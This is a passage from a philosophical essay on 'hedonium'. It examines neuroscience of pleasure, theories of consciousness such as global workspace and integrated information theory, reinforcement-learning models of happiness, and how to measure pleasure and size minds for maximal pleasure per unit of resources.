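Liking reactions increase when researchers stimulate very small parts of the brain called hedonic hotspots. According to *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, Peciña and Berridge found one of about one cubic millimetre in the rat's nucleus accumbens. Injecting an opioid drug there tripled liking reactions to sugar. Injections anywhere in the surrounding region made rats eat two to eight times as much as usual, but only those in the hotspot made them like sugar more.

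Murata and Berridge (2026), in *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, report another hotspot, in a region that receives signals about smell. They injected 13 rats with three drugs, one of them an opioid, each on a different day. Twenty-five minutes after each injection, they ran weak sugar water into the rat's mouth for a minute. Liking reactions rose to between 173% and 198% of their level after an inactive injection. In 12 other rats, they aimed the injections further to the side, and the opioid cut liking reactions to 61%. The opioid made neurons more active only within about a quarter of a millimetre of the injection site.

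The rats showed no liking reactions before the sugar water arrived, so the drugs amplified their response to the sugar and did not produce one on their own. These results therefore don't show that the builder could make hedonium from a cubic millimetre of brain.

The hotspots also seem to work together. After injecting the opioid drug, Murata and Berridge found signs of extra activity in two distant hotspots, although this evidence was weak after they corrected for having checked 22 regions. There is firmer evidence that a hotspot depends on other signals. *Endocannabinoid-Enhanced “Liking” in Nucleus Accumbens Shell Hedonic Hotspot Requires Endogenous Opioid Signals* reports that injecting the accumbens hotspot with anandamide, a cannabis-like chemical that the brain makes, raised liking reactions to an average of 128% of normal. Adding the opioid blocker naloxone eliminated the increase,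 even though the same dose of naloxone had no effect by itself.

All these experiments add a stimulus to a complete brain. The builder needs to know what happens to pleasure when the rest of the brain is removed.

### Pleasure without a cortex

The closest thing to that experiment is damage to the cortex, which handles much of language, planning and detailed perception. Davis and Montag (2019), in *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience*, review the behaviors that remain without it. Rats that lose their cortex soon after birth still groom themselves and fight intruders, and in one set of experiments six out of eight females raised litters. Rats without a cortex also play as much as other rats. When Jaak Panksepp asked 16 graduate students to watch a normal rat play with one that had no cortex and say which was which, most of them got it wrong.

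Small injuries deeper in the brain can do more harm. Young rats with damage to one part of the thalamus pinned each other 73% less often during play and were less inclined to start playing.

Davis and Montag also describe children with hydranencephaly, who are born without a cerebral cortex. The neuroscientist Björn Merker reports that these children smile and laugh when something pleasant happens, and fuss or cry when they dislike something. An adult known as Patient B lost much of his cortex, and the amygdala and hippocampus on both sides, to an infection. His wife and the researchers who studied him thought he still had a full range of emotions. People with this kind of damage to the hippocampus usually can't form lasting memories of new events, so his case suggests that pleasure doesn't need such memories.

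This evidence supports leaving out language and long-term memory, but nobody can ask a rat or a child without speech what the experience is like, and people sometimes react to things without feeling anything. Berridge describes an experiment in which thirsty people were shown happy faces too briefly to notice. They poured and drank more of a fruit drink than people shown neutral faces, and offered to pay more for it, but their ratings of their own mood didn't change. A smile or a lick might likewise occur without any felt pleasure. Berridge puts "liking" in quotation marks when he means the reaction, which may or may not come with a conscious feeling.

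Even if the rats without a cortex do enjoy themselves, they still have lives in which they play, fight and bring up their young, so they are not much like a stripped-down mind. The experiments show that a life needs less brain than one might expect, but they leave open whether pleasure could exist without a life.

### Pleasure as a number in a program

A builder who works with computers might hope to skip the brain and define pleasure as some quantity in a learning program. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose a definition of this kind for happiness. A reinforcement learning agent is a program that takes actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and tries to collect as much reward as possible. It also keeps an estimate, V̂, of how much reward is still to come. Its happiness at step t is

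r_t + γV̂(h′) − V̂(h),

where r_t is the reward it has just received, V̂(h) is its estimate before the step, and V̂(h′) is its estimate afterwards. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In effect, the agent is happy when things turn out better than it expected.

Daswani and Leike illustrate this with Mary, a passenger who gets a free drink just before she hears that the plane's engines have failed. She gets some pleasure from the drink, but her expectations for the future collapse, so she is unhappy overall.

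In another of their examples, an agent can enter a state in which it receives a reward of 2 at every step, with γ set at 0.5. The true value of being there is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + …, which comes to 4. Suppose the agent arrives with an estimate of only 0.1. At the first step its happiness is

2 + (0.5 × 0.1) − 0.1 = 1.95.

If it never changes its estimate, its happiness will be 1.95 at every step. If it learns by raising its estimate after each step by a tenth of its happiness, its happiness shrinks by 5% a step, and the total never exceeds 39, however long it stays. As its estimate approaches 4, its happiness approaches 2 + (0.5 × 4) − 4 = 0, even though it keeps getting the rewards.

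Daswani and Leike prove that any agent that knows its world has an expected happiness of zero. If chance plays a part, good and bad luck cancel out on average. A loop that an agent has learned to predict would therefore produce no happiness.

However, the builder can stop the agent from learning, or reset its estimate to 0.1 after every step. The loop likewise resets the memory of the man who hears his girlfriend accept his proposal, so he is as surprised the billionth time as the first. The builder still can't remove everything that looks like memory, because surprise requires an expectation for the event to exceed, even if the agent never learned that expectation from experience.

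The expectation could be extremely simple. If γ is 0, happiness is the reward minus the expected reward, so a program that repeatedly subtracted 0.1 from 2 would always count as happy. Few people would accept this program as hedonium, and Daswani and Leike don't claim it is, since they set aside whether an agent consciously experiences its happiness.

They also distinguish happiness from pleasure, which they identify with the reward itself. On that view pleasure doesn't require surprise, so the agent that has learned everything still gets 2 units of pleasure at every step. But they point out that adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the problem the agent faces. They use this to argue against equating happiness with reward, and it seems to be just as strong an argument against equating pleasure with reward. A builder could raise an agent's pleasure from 2 to 102 by adding 100 to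 every reward, and the agent would go on choosing the same actions for the same reasons.

Data from people do little to support the surprise formula. Rutledge and colleagues had 18,420 people choose on their phones between sure rewards and gambles, and asked them every few rounds how happy they were. The answers had an average correlation of 0.56 with Daswani and Leike's model and 0.59 with a model that added up rewards. Daswani and Leike call this inconclusive because the expected reward was close to zero, which made surprise and reward hard to distinguish.

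The dopamine experiments are stronger evidence against treating surprise as pleasure. Engineers call Daswani and Leike's quantity the temporal difference error, and dopamine is closely connected with it in parts of the mammalian brain. If this signal were pleasure, rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine should have stopped liking sugar, but they still liked it.

Some researchers include a signed number in their models of feeling but do not suppose that the number is enough to produce feeling. Blum and Blum (2021), in *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness*, design a machine in which many unconscious processors compete to broadcast one message at a time to all the others. Each processor gives its message a weight, positive if it rates the content as cheerful and negative if it rates it as depressing. The Blums attribute the machine's feelings to its whole organisation,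 including the rich inner language of its messages and its constant prediction and learning. On their account, keeping only the positive weights would remove what makes the machine feel anything.

### Agents with desires but no sensations

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider a very different sort of program. Their main examples are the agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent combines a language model with a file that records its memories and goals in English. One agent had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, and it invited every resident and asked what they would like to do there. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that on most theories of belief and desire, agents like these have both.

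Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that language agents have sensory pleasure if such pleasure is a distinctive feeling or a hedonic tone, because they see little reason to expect the agents' representations to have the right structure. Attitudinal theories make it more plausible that the agents have sensory pleasure. If having an experience is just representing the world in a certain way, an agent could have a pleasant one by representing something and wanting to have that representation. On Schroeder's theory, an agent would need to represent how well its desires were being satisfied overall. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that programmers could arrange this by having the language model consider, after each action, how far the action had advanced the agent's goals.

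This depends on a broad notion of experience. If an experience has to feel like something, an agent that only represents and wants things may have no sensations for its desires to be about. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that it could still have propositional pleasure, which is enough for well-being on some versions of hedonism. This reply is unlikely to satisfy hedonists who value pleasure for how it feels.

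A Smallville agent has nearly everything that Bostrom's AI would leave out, including memory, language and plans, but it may lack pleasure, the only thing the AI was trying to keep. A builder who thought such agents could have pleasure would still want to simplify them, perhaps to a file with one desire and one report that it had been fulfilled. But the sentences in the file count as beliefs and desires only because the language model reads them and acts on them, so the builder would have to keep running a language model too.

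## Whether a stripped-down process would feel anything

A Smallville agent might have well-being on some theories and still feel nothing. A simulated hedonic hotspot might also feel nothing, as might any other process that a builder copies because it accompanies pleasure in the brain. Felt pleasure is a conscious experience, so the builder has to keep whatever consciousness requires as well as whatever makes an experience pleasant. Researchers disagree about what consciousness requires, and the design that needs the fewest resources to be conscious under one theory may feel nothing under another.

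### Could ten neurons be conscious?

Much of what a brain does is unconscious. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once, such as those for speech, memory and planning. The Blums' machine, in which processors compete to broadcast a message, is one version of this idea.

A workspace doesn't have to be big. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025) discusses a network in which two outlying neurons connect to a small loop of neurons that acts as the workspace. The network seems to meet the theory's conditions. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) says around ten neurons are needed. A human brain has roughly 85 billion, enough for 8.5 billion networks of that size.

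Defenders of the theory generally deny that such a network would be conscious, which implies that the network lacks something consciousness requires. Albantakis argues that adding a minimum size or a requirement of living tissue is unscientific if the condition explains nothing and only avoids an uncomfortable result. *A Case for AI Consciousness* points out that most functional theories have the same problem. Theorists prefer simple theories, and a small system can easily satisfy a simple condition.

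The theory may be incomplete, though. Researchers have mainly used it to explain which information is conscious in people, and all people may meet some further condition that the theory leaves out. If so, ten neurons might feel nothing, and the builder would have to find the missing condition before working out the resources needed to meet it. The network would also need something pleasant to broadcast. If its only signal is either on or off, it is hard to see what would make that signal pleasure and not pain.

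According to higher-order theories, a pleasure is conscious only if the mind also represents itself as having it, through a further thought or a kind of inner perception. Bramble's unnoticed pleasures would then be unconscious, and a hedonist who values pleasure for how it feels would have no reason to make them. The builder would have to add self-monitoring, which might take only one process that registers sweetness and a second that registers the first. But if the second process requires concepts of oneself and of pleasure, even the simplest conscious mind would need more intelligence than a newborn baby has.

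Some higher-order theorists accept that a mind can represent itself as having a pleasure that isn't there, and that this would feel just like having one. If they are right, the builder could leave out the reward circuitry and keep only the mistaken self-monitoring, which is nearly the opposite of what Bostrom's AI does.

### Conscious grids

On integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, a system's behaviour doesn't settle whether it is conscious. What matters is how much its parts affect one another, which Tononi measures with a quantity called Φ (phi). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, gives a simplified definition. Divide the system into two parts, A and B. Hold B's inputs fixed, choose A's inputs at random, and measure how uncertain B's outputs become. Call this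 EI(A→B), the effective information from A to B. For each division,

Φ(A, B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A),

and the Φ of the whole system is the value for the division across which the parts affect each other least, after an adjustment for their sizes.

Supporters of the theory usually illustrate it with networks of three to six on-off units, so a conscious system could be even smaller than a ten-neuron workspace. But its hardware would need feedback. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) explains that a feed-forward system, in which signals never return to an earlier part, has a Φ of zero even if it does exactly the same job as a system with feedback.

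Ordinary computers also score low on Φ, whatever software they run. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Christof Koch suspect that a computer simulating a human brain in detail would break down into many tiny systems with low Φ. They point out that a computer simulating a giant star doesn't bend space-time either. However, according to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be conscious. A builder who accepts the theory should therefore wire the right causal structure into the hardware, since software would make very little difference.

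Aaronson objects that a high Φ is too easy to get. He describes a system that multiplies a list of n numbers by a fixed matrix, chosen so that every large group of outputs depends heavily on every large group of inputs. If each number is between 0 and p − 1, the system's Φ is (n/2) log₂ p, which is half the information in it. If n were around 10¹⁴, which Aaronson thinks existing computers could manage, Φ would exceed any plausible figure for a human brain. Yet the system would only be doing the kind of arithmetic that a DVD player uses to correct reading errors.

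Tononi replied that such systems are conscious. Aaronson reports in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that Tononi added that even a flat square grid of XOR gates would be. An XOR gate with two inputs outputs 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match. A square grid of n gates has √n gates along each side, so cutting it down the middle severs about √n connections, and its Φ grows roughly in proportion to √n. A grid of a million gates would have a Φ on the order of 1,000. A single line of gates, however long, can be split by severing one link, so its Φ stays tiny.

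Pruss (2024), in *A bit more fun with Integrated Information Theory*, notes that the grid's Φ can still grow with √n even when every gate outputs 0 and nothing changes. A builder could presumably run such a grid on very little energy.

Tononi thinks evidence should decide the matter, since people also once thought it was common sense that the Sun went round the Earth. Removing the cerebellum hardly affects a person's consciousness, even though it has about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cortex. The theory would predict this, because the cerebellum's modules have few connections with each other. Tononi also points out that even a blank wall has a rich spatial structure for the person looking at it, because every point is to the left or right of others, and near to them or far away. He argues that a grid has the kind of structure needed to create this experience.

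Aaronson finds none of this persuasive. He thinks people should replace a theory that implies a grid of gates is conscious, just as they would replace a new thermometer that showed boiling water was colder than ice. He also asks how Tononi knows that the cerebellum has no consciousness of its own. If common sense can't rule out a conscious grid, it can't rule out a conscious cerebellum either, so the theory gets no credit for predicting that the cerebellum is unconscious. A rope looks structured too, yet the theory assigns almost no consciousness to a line of gates. Aaronson later clarified, in *Integrated Information Theory*, that he could accept a theory that gave the grid some consciousness, but that he objects to how arbitrarily this one assigns it.

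The point about the cerebellum seems right to me, and it is a problem for anyone trying to build hedonium. The evidence for the theory comes from people who can report their experiences, which a grid can't do.

Even if Tononi is right, the grid would not be hedonium, because it would have something like an experience of empty space, which needn't be pleasant. A higher Φ might not help. A contributor to Scientific American's *Consciousness and "Crazyism"* asks what a greater amount of consciousness could mean, since the theory's supporters don't claim that the grid has more experiences than a person, or louder ones. The builder would need to know which causal structure amounts to pleasure, and couldn't find out just by looking at what a system does. *Of maps and grids*, by Grasso, Haun and Tononi, describes two networks that do the same job, but on their theory only one of them can account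 for the experience of space.

Biological views might rule out both the grid and the program. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) acknowledges that a digital simulation may not be conscious if consciousness depends on the brain's chemistry, metabolism or electromagnetic fields. The cheapest conscious system might then be a very small animal, or a scrap of nervous tissue supplied with sugar and oxygen, and the builder would have to pay to keep it alive.

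### When a stored answer replaces the process

People often say that a simulated brain can't be conscious because simulated water isn't wet. Kanai and Ma reply that this doesn't follow. If consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, a computer could have the same organisation as a brain and not merely describe it. To show what the computer would have to preserve, they use a system with two on-off values, x and y, and an on-off input, u. At each step,

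new x = old y, new y = old x XOR u,

and the output is x. They don't suggest that anything so simple is conscious.

Suppose x and y both start at 0 and the input stays at 1. The pair (x, y) goes through (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0), and then returns to (0, 0). The output is 0, 0, 1, 1, over and over. This makes it a convenient model of a looped moment, and a builder could produce the same output with four different machines:

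| Machine | Correct output for this loop | Correct output if the input changes | One lasting part that does the job of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two registers that update each other | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A feed-forward circuit with new parts for every step | Yes, until its parts run out | Yes, until its parts run out | No |
| A table listing the output for every history of inputs | Yes, as far as the table goes | Yes, as far as the table goes | No |
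| A recording of 0, 0, 1, 1 | Yes | No | No |

The registers also respond correctly to interference. If someone changes x to 1 at the first step, they output 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, with the whole pattern delayed by one step. Changing the first digit of the recording affects only that digit, so the recording outputs 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0.

If only inputs and outputs matter, a complete lookup table is as good as the registers. Albantakis notes that someone could interpret even global workspace theory this way, so that an enormous table would count as a workspace. Kanai and Ma think consciousness probably depends on the internal mechanism, which the table leaves out. However, a complete table would use far more resources. Listing the output for every history of up to 20 inputs takes about 2.1 million entries, whereas the system the table replaces stores two digits.

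The recording is much more tempting. A bliss loop always gets the same input, so the builder needs only four digits and can throw away everything that would have handled other inputs. It may seem strange that a loop's feelings could depend on what it would have done with other inputs, when it never gets any. The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a problem of this kind in 1989 with an imaginary machine called Olympia, most of whose parts stand idle.

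Anyone who thinks idle parts make no difference has to explain why a recording of a computation isn't just as good as the computation. Kanai and Ma's view and integrated information theory both allow idle parts to matter. Albantakis says that under integrated information theory, even silent neurons can contribute to an experience if their connections work, and that researchers are testing this prediction. Until someone settles the question, a builder can't safely remove a part just because it never does anything.

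Smaller tables may be harmless. Bostrom's AI saves resources by looking up the results of common computations. The builder of the two registers could likewise replace the XOR gate with a table of four rows, one for each combination of x and u. The registers would still hold x and y and would still respond to interference in the same way. So on Kanai and Ma's view, the danger comes from replacing the states themselves, not from looking up how one state leads to the next. (Integrated information theory might disagree even here, because it depends on the hardware.)

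The same distinction helps with coarse simulation. Suppose a program tracks only how many neurons are active in each group. If those numbers and the input always determine what the numbers will be a moment later, the simulation has captured a self-contained process. If two patterns with the same numbers can lead to different results, the simulation has left out something that affects the process. Even a self-contained process might be the wrong one, because consciousness could depend on finer details. Kanai and Ma leave open which level of detail matters.

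### Does the program mean what it says?

In *Hedonium's semantic problem*, Armstrong (2015) argues that a small, isolated bliss program might not be a happy mind because its symbols might not refer to anything. He starts from John Searle's Chinese Room argument that a system can follow rules for manipulating symbols without understanding them. Armstrong agrees that rules alone don't give symbols meaning. Searle thinks organic brains are special, but Armstrong thinks symbols get their meaning by corresponding to a world, which lets a mind make predictions and check them.

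To illustrate this, he compares Napoleon's mind with three other processes that manipulate symbols in exactly the same way. One deals with a virtual world, and Armstrong thinks its symbols still have meaning because it can test its predictions there. Another is a Boltzmann brain, which forms from random particles and happens to match Napoleon's. Nothing around it corresponds to the battle it seems to be fighting, and Armstrong calls it "literally insane".

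A program could keep a variable called "My_happiness" at its maximum and internally repeat that it has ultimate happiness, but those words can't make it happy. If English speakers swapped the meanings of "happiness" and "suffering", the program would run exactly as before, yet anyone who judged it by its words would now have to call it miserable.

Armstrong wants the whole program to have only one sensible interpretation. He would check whether it makes good predictions and whether the relations among its symbols are detailed enough to rule out other readings. He would also check that each concept behaves as it should, preferably without a programmer having coded that behaviour directly. For example, nostalgia for childhood should arise when the agent sees a house like the one it grew up in.

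A program that passes these checks can't be very small. If its bliss involves remembering an earlier happy day, it has to form memories, retrieve them and use them every time it runs. It can't just contain the address of its memories, because someone could store something else there without altering the program.

If a stripped-down process's bliss involves expecting more happiness, the process needs expectations that can turn out wrong and that it can revise. If it repeats in an identical loop, the expectation is either always right or always wrong, and Armstrong thinks it then no longer counts as an expectation. His reasoning leads to a large population of varied agents that explore, make choices and interact, and happen to be extremely happy. He probably wouldn't object to making them, but he isn't sure "hedonium" is the right word for them.

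The argument works well against a program that is called happy only because of the name of one of its variables. It is also a problem for designs based on theories like Schroeder's, on which pleasure represents how well one's desires are satisfied. It is weaker if pleasure is a feeling that doesn't represent anything. For example, a Boltzmann brain that matched the brain of someone with a toothache would falsely believe it had teeth, but it might still be in pain.

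The point about expectations seems too strong. The man waiting for his girlfriend's answer has an expectation because of how he would react to a yes or a no, and this would be true even if the minute happened only once. But the builder would then have to keep the parts of him that could react to a no, which a recording lacks.

One commenter under the post argued that what gives symbols their meaning and what makes experience possible are different questions. The commenter cited the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whose conditions for conscious experience include that it be available to the whole system and seem to happen now. On this view, even if Armstrong is right that happiness requires more machinery than people expect, that only limits how much pleasure a builder can get from a given amount of matter. The commenter saw no reason the machinery would have to be as complex as a human, since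 an animal could probably be just as happy.

Armstrong replied that the minimum should be above the human level, because it has to include a mind and enough interaction with an environment to give its symbols meaning. But he acknowledged that this depends on defining happiness as something only sophisticated agents can have. A hedonist doesn't have to define it that way. If a rat enjoys sugar water, it feels pleasure, and a design no more complex than a rat would be enough.

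Another commenter suggested filling the universe with wireheaded humans, or just their brains, which would presumably feel real pleasure without having worthwhile lives. It would be surprising if the builder had to give them better lives after moving them onto a computer. Armstrong questioned whether people who never used their memories would still be human in any important sense. That doubt may be a good reason not to make them, but it doesn't show that they would feel no pleasure.

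### Designing pleasure as an engineering problem

In *Illusionists should try to build hedonium*, the blogger jacktlab thinks people should start designing it. Illusionists about consciousness believe that experiences are real but don't have the private, indescribable and non-physical qualities that many people attribute to them. On jacktlab's version of the view, pain is a physical state with a certain function, not something extra that the state produces. If pleasure is like this too, anyone who builds the right functional state has built pleasure, and finding out what that state is takes ordinary scientific work.

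The essay compares consciousness to life. Explaining reproduction and self-regulation helped explain life because life consisted of such capacities, with no further essence to find. Some nineteenth-century biologists, who believed that living things contained a vital force, might still have complained that this left life itself unexplained. An illusionist would also study pleasure through a system's capacities, by asking what it represents, what it seeks and avoids, and how it keeps track of its own state.

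The proposed project would collect the existing evidence about pleasure and pain, then look for features that indicate when a system has them. Researchers would use these features to design prototypes, and build the pleasant ones if that was cheap. jacktlab is about 60% confident in illusionism but about 75% confident that some form of the project is worthwhile. The higher second figure makes sense because, even if illusionism is false, a working copy of the mechanism behind pleasure might still produce pleasure on the right hardware.

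One commenter thought the essay understated how radical illusionism is. If the felt qualities of experience don't exist, making hedonium would mean trying to build the smallest machine that falsely believes it has pleasant feelings. Illusionists can reply that people also falsely believe this about themselves and that their pleasures still matter, but then illusionists have to explain why those pleasures matter.

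jacktlab admits that this is difficult. People tend to laugh when they are pleased and curse when they are hurt, but most of us don't think an animal's pain is unimportant because it can't curse. Someone who believes in special felt qualities can say that whatever produces them is what matters. An illusionist has to choose among the functional features directly, and jacktlab has doubts about whether anyone can justify such a choice.

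The choice greatly affects what hedonium would be. Another commenter warned that the smallest system with pleasure might have it only in the trivial sense in which a thermostat has a goal. If seeking something and settling down after getting it were enough for pleasure to matter, the builder could fill the universe with devices little more complicated than thermostats. If pleasure mattered only in a creature that could think about its own state and care how things went, each unit might need to be much larger. The builder could learn from neuroscience which of these features a brain has, but not which of them make its pleasure worth copying.

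### Copying a mistake

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that an AI using the wrong test for pleasure might discard something essential and fill the universe with processes that are "unconscious and completely worthless". He compares them to a smiley-face sticker photocopied trillions of times. By "essential" he means essential by the standards implicit in human values, so the AI could make this mistake even if it understood perfectly how brains work. He doesn't claim that stripped-down minds would feel nothing, and he says it is unclear how desirable they would be even if they felt a lot.

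Making more copies of one design does not reduce the risk that it feels nothing, because the copies will either all feel pleasure or all feel nothing. If a builder used a billion very different designs instead, some of them would probably feel pleasure.

A builder could make a series of reasonable decisions and end up with a design that probably doesn't work. Suppose that removing some part of a mind would reduce the resources it needs by 20%, with a 10% chance of ending all pleasure. The expected loss is smaller than the saving, so removing the part increases the expected amount of pleasure per unit of resources. But if the builder makes 20 cuts like this, each saving 20% of the resources still needed and each carrying an independent 10% risk, the chance that the final design produces any pleasure is only about 12%.

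The final design uses 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, of the resources the original did. The chance that it still feels anything is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Its expected pleasure per unit of resources is more than ten times the original's, but a universe full of it would have an 88% chance of containing no pleasure. Someone who cares only about expected pleasure should choose this design, but someone who wants to be fairly sure of producing some pleasure should stop cutting much earlier or use several designs.

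Testing could make some of the cuts safer. Researchers might switch off part of a volunteer's brain for an hour, switch it back on, and ask her what the hour was like. This could work for language, because she could describe the experience afterwards, but it wouldn't work for memory, because she might have enjoyed the hour and be unable to recall it.

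## How pleasure is measured, and whether few large minds beat many small ones

To work out how much pleasure a design yields per joule, a builder has to measure the pleasure as well as the energy. The builder needs to know how many times as much pleasure one mind produces as another, not just which feels better. If mind A uses a hundred times as much energy as mind B, A is the better design only if it produces more than a hundred times as much pleasure. The builder also has to be able to compare very different minds this way, because the rival designs may have little in common.

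Two metres is twice as long as one metre, and the lengths of two unrelated objects can be added together. The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2016) doubts that pleasure is like length in these respects. He notes that most economists share this doubt, although philosophers tend to be more optimistic. Anyone who disagrees with him has to explain what one unit of pleasure is.

### What one unit of pleasure might be

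Edgeworth's unit of pleasure was the smallest increase a person can notice. In principle, an experimenter could start with someone who feels neither good nor bad, raise her pleasure very slowly, and count one unit each time she noticed a difference. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, describe a similar thought experiment. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, argue that data on consumers' choices would be enough to compare people in such units.

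Differences that nobody notices may also matter. Suppose someone can't tell state A from state B, or B from C, but finds C worse than A. At least one of the unnoticed steps must have made things worse. The utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö therefore counts steps that people can detect only indirectly, by comparing each state with a third.

The number of steps might measure how well a mind tells its feelings apart rather than how strong they are. Knutsson imagines that Adam can perceive twice as many increments of displeasure as Bob. Adam doesn't necessarily suffer twice as badly, since he may be better at distinguishing similar feelings. Tännsjö replies that more sensitive minds do count for more, and that a hedonistic utilitarian should be happy to accept this.

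The steps may also differ in size. People notice a change in loudness when it exceeds a roughly fixed percentage of the current level, and pleasure might work the same way. If each noticeable step were a 10% increase, a pleasure 100 times as strong as another would be only about 48 steps above it. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that pain may get worse by amounts too small to notice, in which case counting noticeable steps would be a poor guide to the most intense experiences.

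Another way to measure pleasure is to ask what a subject would trade for it. If someone would swap ten minutes in a warm bath for one minute of her favourite song, the song counts as ten times as pleasant per minute. This gives ratios only within one subject's experiences. It can't compare a butterfly's pleasure with a human's, because no subject has lived as both.

People's choices can also be a bad guide to their pleasure. Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, describes someone who injects a drug with a needle that may carry HIV. The drug probably doesn't give her more pleasure than the suffering she risks. Choices are even less reliable in a designed mind, because the designer can make it choose anything, or strip it down so far that it might be unable to choose at all. Tomasik points out that a computer can print that its experience is worth being tortured for,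 and that such a report means something only if it reflects what is going on inside the computer.

A builder could instead count neurons or measure neural activity. Shriver, in *What Neuron Counts Can and Can’t Tell Us about Moral Weight*, says that neuron counts are measurable and correlate to some extent with relevant mental abilities. Rethink Priorities, the research group that published his report, concluded that neuron counts can't be the only measure of how much an animal matters morally, but that researchers shouldn't dismiss them entirely.

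Neuron counts are much less useful for designing hedonium. A person has about as many neurons when bored as when ecstatic. If all neural activity counted equally as pleasure, the builder would only need the hardware that produced the most activity of any kind per joule. The builder has to count only the activity that makes an experience pleasant, and decide how much pleasure each kind produces. Knutsson makes the same point about imaginary "hedonometers" that read pleasure from a brain. To calibrate one, someone must already know which process in one brain is twice as pleasant as some process in another.

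### Units for unfamiliar hardware

In a reply to Shulman's post on hedonium, Knutsson (2017) compares pleasure per joule with fear and pride per joule. Without knowing what the units are, nobody can say whether a joule could produce as many units of fear ("fearons") as units of pride ("pridons"). Knutsson thinks that talk of units of pleasure and pain per joule has a similar problem.

Counting noticeable differences doesn't obviously solve the problem of measuring pleasure, because someone would have to specify what a new kind of hardware must do for a noticeable difference to occur. Knutsson adds that a machine built to maximise such differences might seem to have "cheated". A mind might be able to tell apart a million degrees of mild contentment but never feel anything better than a pleasant afternoon. If a person in ecstasy is only a thousand noticeable steps above neutral, the contented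 mind gets a thousand times her score, but few hedonists would want to fill a galaxy with such minds for that reason.

The builder needs a unit of pleasure only when comparing different experiences. If two computers produce exactly the same experience and one uses half the energy, it is twice as efficient however anyone measures pleasure. But suppose one minute of the man's pleasure when his girlfriend accepts his proposal uses as much energy as 50 minutes of a butterfly's pleasure in sipping nectar. If he is 200 noticeable steps above neutral and the butterfly is 20 steps above it, the butterfly minutes total 1,000 to his 200. But if a well-informed judge would trade 500 butterfly minutes for one of his, his minute is worth ten times as much as the 50 butterfly minutes.

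Knutsson thinks judgements about amounts of happiness and suffering, at least across large and varied populations, are partly value judgements. If he is right, two builders could agree on all the neuroscience and still disagree about which design is hedonium.

### Many mild pleasures or a few intense ones

Knutsson points out that a hedonistic utilitarian wants the greatest sum of pleasure, which hardware could reach either by combining many units in one intense experience or by spreading them over many mild ones. Hedonium therefore need not be the most intense pleasure possible, though people often imagine it that way.

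For example, suppose an ecstatic mind produces 1,000 units of pleasure a second from 500 joules, and a mildly contented mind produces one unit a second from a tenth of a joule. The ecstatic mind yields 2 units per joule and the contented mind yields 10. With the energy that one ecstatic mind uses, the builder could run 5,000 contented ones and get five times as much pleasure, but the best experience anywhere in that universe would be fairly ordinary.

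A pleasure can also be large without being intense. In *Experience size*, the forum writer trammell (2024) defines an experience as everything one subject feels at once, including a whole field of vision and feelings of pressure all over the body. Warmth throughout the body might be no more intense than warmth in one hand, but there seems to be more of it. So a builder could use spare computing power to make a pleasure more intense, make it larger, or start another mind.

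### The best size for a mind

A simple model shows what the choice between large and small minds depends on. Suppose again that pleasure grows as a power of computation, so that a mind using c units of computation produces cᵃ units of pleasure. Each mind also has a fixed overhead f, in the same units as c. This covers whatever every mind needs separately, including any processing it must do before it can feel anything. The pleasure per unit of resources is

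cᵃ / (c + f).

Enlarging a mind is worthwhile as long as its pleasure grows by a larger percentage than its total cost. When c rises by 1%, pleasure rises by about a × 1%, and the total cost rises by c/(c + f) × 1%. For a between 0 and 1, these are equal when

c = af / (1 − a).

If a is 0.5, the best size is c = f, so half of each mind's resources go to overhead. If a is 0.9, the best size is 9f, and if a is 0.99, it is 99f. If a is 1 or more, pleasure always grows by a larger percentage than resource use, so larger minds always produce more pleasure per unit of resources.

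Here is how much pleasure a builder would get from a million units of resources if each mind had an overhead of one unit:

| Exponent a | 500,000 minds, c = 1 | 100,000 minds, c = 9 | One mind, c = 999,999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 500,000 | 722,000 | 251,000 |
| 1 | 500,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1.1 | 500,000 | 1,121,000 | 3,981,000 |

At an exponent of 0.5, one vast mind would forgo nearly all the available pleasure. At 1.1, one vast mind would produce about eight times as much as the smallest minds in the table. At exactly 1, larger minds produce more only because a smaller share of their resources goes to overhead, so making them larger gains little once that share is small. Minds with c = 99 already produce 99% of the maximum.

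When the exponent is below 1, the best size also depends heavily on the overhead, f. If a network of ten neurons is enough for consciousness, f could be tiny, and with an exponent of 0.5 the best minds would be tiny too. If a mind needs the equivalent of a rat's brain before it can feel anything, the best minds would have to be larger than that.

The exponent might vary with a mind's size. Adding parts to a very simple mind might greatly enrich its experience, while a mind the size of a planet would use a growing share of its energy to send signals between distant parts. In that case, pleasure might grow faster than resource use at first and slower later, and the best size would be somewhere in between.

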